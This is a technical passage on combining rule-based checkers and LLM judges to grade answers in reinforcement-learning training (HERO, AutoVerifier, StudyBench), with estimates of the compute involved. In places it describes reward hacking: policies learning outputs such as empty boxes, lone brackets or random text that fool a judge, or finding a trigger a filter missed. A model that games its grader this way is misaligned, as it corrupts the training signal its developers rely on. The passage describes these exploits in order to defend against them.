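### Other ways to combine checkers

Changing the order, or giving one checker a different task, changes which errors get through.

| Design | Main protection | Main weakness |
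|---|---|---|
| Judge rechecks what the rule rejects | Recovers false negatives | Any output that fools the judge |
| Both must accept | Removes false positives | Correct answers that either one rejects |
| Rules remove malformed answers, then the judge decides | Blocks empty boxes and lone symbols | Exploits that look like answers |
| HERO: a reward model ranks answers within the rule's verdicts | Keeps accepted answers above rejected ones | Problems on which the rule rejects everything |
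| AutoVerifier: code decides the cases it covers, a judge the rest | Corrects recurring judge errors | New kinds of answer |

If both checkers must accept an answer, an exploit that gets past the judge must also get past the rule, which an empty box can't do. But recall can't exceed the rule's. General-Verifier rejects an estimated 2 per cent of the correct answers that Math-Verify accepts, so requiring both would give a recall of about 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the cascade. On ordinary answers the benefit is not worth the lost recall, because Math-Verify accepts hardly any wrong answers for the judge to reject.

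The design makes more sense where rules accept wrong answers. If a question asks for a factored polynomial, for example, a judge that reads the question can reject an unfactored answer that the symbolic comparison accepted. The design may also help with complicated mathematical objects, since Math-Verify accepted most of the wrong answers in Aggarwal and colleagues' selected set.

Rules can also serve the narrower purpose of rejecting malformed answers before they reach the judge, such as an empty box, a box with only punctuation, or a string many times longer than the reference. This would have stopped the brackets and at least some of the random text that R1-Distill-Verifier wrongly accepted. The filter takes very little compute and shouldn't lower recall much, provided it accepts word answers such as "odd", which a stricter filter requiring a parseable expression would reject. But a filter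 blocks only outputs that its programmer expected, and if it misses even one trigger, the policy may find that one later.

### HERO: a reward model inside the rule's verdicts

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), combines Math-Verify with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that scores a mathematical solution on a continuous scale. The reward model would make a poor judge in an ordinary cascade. On HardVerify-Math, with a score threshold of 1, it accepted 91.7 per cent of the correct answers but also 46.4 per cent of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 lowered these rates to 62.4 and 18.1 per cent.

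HERO therefore uses the scores only to rank rollouts that received the same verdict from the rule. For each problem, it separates the accepted rollouts from the rejected ones and rescales the scores in each set to a number $z$ between 0 and 1. The reward is then

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the rule rejects} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta z & \text{if the rule accepts} \end{cases}$$

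Rejected rollouts get rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. As long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, no rejected rollout can get a higher reward than an accepted one. The table shows an invented group of five rollouts, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.1.

| Rollout | Reward model's score | HERO's reward | Advantage with HERO | Advantage with the rule alone |
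|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | −2 | −0.1 | −1.00 | −0.82 |
| Wrong, rejected | 1 | 0.0 | −0.80 | −0.82 |
| Correct, but rejected | 4 | 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.82 |
| Correct, accepted | 3 | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.22 |
| Correct, accepted | 5 | 1.1 | +1.41 | +1.22 |

Within a mixed group, HERO reduces the penalty for a wrongly rejected answer, but the answer's advantage is still negative. A judge that recognised the answer as correct would have given it the full reward.

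The reward model has a much larger effect when the rule rejects a whole group. With the rule alone, every advantage is zero. With HERO, the three rejected rollouts above would have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22 if they made up the whole group. A smaller $\alpha$ would not change these advantages, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. On problems where the rule never accepts an answer, the policy is in effect training on the reward model alone. This provides a signal where there was none, but brings back the danger that led DeepSeek to stop using such models for reasoning tasks.

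HERO also multiplies the rewards for each problem by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores vary more. If the same division came after this multiplication, it would cancel the weight.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with HERO and report a score of 66.3 on problems with hard-to-verify answers, compared with 57.1 using the rule alone and 54.6 using the reward model alone. The gain over the rule may depend on how they configured Math-Verify. Verl's module has much higher recall on HardVerify-Math than a direct call to the library, and their description of the baseline could fit either. In the same test, General-Verifier, a trained judge, recognised 49.5 per cent of the correct answers and accepted 6.3 per cent of the wrong ones, and verl's rule-based module did better on both counts.

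### AutoVerifier: turning recurring errors into code

In an ordinary cascade, only the rule's acceptances are final. AutoVerifier, which Zhao and colleagues released in August 2026, also lets rules make final rejections, but only in cases they were built to handle. Its rules are many small programs, each of which returns "correct", "incorrect" or no verdict. They run in a fixed order, and the first verdict stands. If none gives a verdict, GPT-5.4-Mini grades the answer.

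A larger model, GPT-5.5, helped to build these programs from 5,000 labelled examples:

1. The researchers ran the current checker on the examples and grouped its recurring errors.
2. For each pattern, GPT-5.5 proposed a rule, with examples that it should decide and similar ones that it should get right or leave alone.
3. If ordinary code could express the rule, it became a program. Otherwise it became guidance in the judge's prompt.
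4. The researchers ran each new program on all 5,000 examples and discarded it if it caused a new error.

One such program handles questions that ask for a short answer, such as a person's name. It rejects a response that describes how to look up the name and then names someone else, but it gives no verdict if the response might contain an alias, because recognizing one requires knowledge of the world.

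After ten rounds, Zhao and colleagues stopped changing the checker and tested it on four benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 93.05 per cent, against 91.29 per cent for the same judge and prompt without the programs. The programs decided 2,665 cases, which cut calls to the judge by 32 per cent, and prevented 149 errors the judge would have made. All their verdicts matched the benchmarks' labels. A small set of generic shortcuts decided 502 cases and introduced 15 new errors, so the testing in step 4 seems to matter.

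AutoVerifier beats the best competing result on each benchmark by only 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points, or about three to six items, although the paper claims a large margin over earlier verifiers. The improvement over its own judge is better evidence that the programs help. It is less certain how much they would help in mathematics, because programs for symbolic expressions and intervals made only 175 of the 2,665 decisions, while programs for multiple-choice answers and fixed verdicts such as "yes" made 1,016.

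The programs that detect invalid or conflicting outputs are similar to the filter for malformed answers. They decided only 207 cases but corrected 38 errors, and removing them lowered average accuracy by 0.43 points, more than removing any other group. These cases came from fixed benchmarks, where no policy was learning to exploit gaps in the grading, so they don't show how well the programs would work in training.

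### Using different checkers for scores and rewards

A project can also score models with a cascade but train them with rules alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *StudyBench*, a benchmark that tests how well models learn physics from textbooks. For published scores, a rule grades each answer first, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rechecks the answers the rule rejects. When a training method needs a reward, they provide only the rule, to avoid reward hacking. They accept that the rule will reject some correct answers in training, and use the model to recover such answers in scoring.

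StudyBench reduces the rule's false negatives in another way. A language model labels each reference answer in advance as one of nine types, including number, expression, equation, interval and ordered tuple, and the checker applies a different rule to each type. The label distinguishes the interval (2, 5) from the point (2, 5), so the checker doesn't have to process the question. Labelling takes only one model call per reference answer, however many rollouts the policy later produces. Even with the label, a rule for short phrases still has to recognise paraphrases.

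### Why one judge adds 6 per cent and another 26

Huang and colleagues report that their cascade with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lengthened training by 25.7 per cent. Their runs took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs. If a run with rules alone takes that long, the judge adds about 18 hours, or nearly 600 GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues report that TinyV added only about 6 per cent to the time per step.

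A rough estimate shows what determines the compute required. A language model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter policy writes 1,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, and half are correct. With a rule recall of 0.93, the judge receives 535 answers. Suppose the judge reads 300 tokens per call and any written reasoning takes 600 tokens. These lengths are assumed rather than measured.

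| Judge | Calls | Tokens written per call | Computation relative to writing the rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, direct verdict, after the rule | 535 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.5 billion, with reasoning, after the rule | 535 | 600 | 10% |
| 1.5 billion, with reasoning, no rule | 1,000 | 600 | 19% |
| 7 billion, with reasoning, after the rule | 535 | 600 | 48% |
| 72 billion, direct verdict, after the rule | 535 | 1 | 166% |

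For the first row, the calculation is 535 × 301 × 1.5/7, or about 34,500, compared with one million tokens for the policy. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to update the policy, and including it would make every percentage smaller. The estimate shows why Xu and colleagues didn't use their 72-billion-parameter labelling model during training, even though that model can give a direct verdict.

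Model size can't explain the difference between the two measured overheads, because both judges have 1.5 billion parameters and both policies have about 7 billion. The share of answers sent to the judge probably can't explain it either. Xu and colleagues trained on questions that produce many false negatives, so their judge, TinyV, probably received at least as large a share of the answers as the other judge did.

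The most likely cause is written reasoning. It increases the time taken even more than the amount of computation, because a model can read a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its tokens one at a time. TinyV's verdict takes about one token, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reasons at length. If the training program waits for every verdict before updating the policy, one very long judgment can delay the whole batch.

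The two versions of TinyV allow a closer comparison, because they are the same size and come from the same project. Xu and colleagues give a training time of 18.7 hours for TinyV and 53.7 hours for TinyV-Think. If both figures are for a full run with the policy, and TinyV accounts for 6 per cent of the time, the run would take about 17.7 hours without a judge. TinyV would then add about one hour and TinyV-Think about 36.

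That would be an increase of roughly 200 per cent, far more than the 25.7 per cent that Huang and colleagues measured for another reasoning judge of the same size. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the judge's prompt to keep its reasoning short, but reasoning length alone may not explain the difference. They also used 32 newer GPUs and allowed rollouts of 8,192 tokens, while Xu and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs and limited rollouts to 3,072 or 4,096. If the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment wrote longer solutions, a judgment that took the same time would make up a smaller share of each step.

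### Where the judge runs

The time and number of GPUs needed also depend on how the judge shares hardware with the policy. Huang and colleagues ran both on the same GPUs. In each step, the policy generates rollouts, the judge grades them, and then the policy trains. When the judge is idle, the program moves it out of GPU memory to make room for the policy. This avoids setting aside a GPU for the judge, but moving models takes time, and the policy is idle while the judge grades.

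The main alternatives are to reserve some GPUs for the judge or to run it on a separate server. The judge can then start grading short rollouts while the policy is still generating long ones. A separate server can also grade answers for several training runs at once, although sending answers over a network adds some delay.

Reserving GPUs for the judge doesn't reduce the total work. If 32 GPUs need 25.7 per cent more time with a judge, and the work divides perfectly, a developer would have to reserve six or seven for the judge to keep up. The other 25 or 26 would then take about 25.7 per cent longer to do the policy's work, so the run would be no faster. Any saving has to come from time that the GPUs would otherwise spend idle or moving models. As the policy improves, fewer of its answers go to the judge, so some of the GPUs reserved for the first steps may be idle later.

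GPU memory limits how a developer can run a larger judge. At two bytes per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge takes up about 3 gigabytes and fits easily beside a policy on an 80-gigabyte GPU. A 72-billion-parameter judge needs about 144 gigabytes, so the developer must split it across several GPUs or store it at lower precision.
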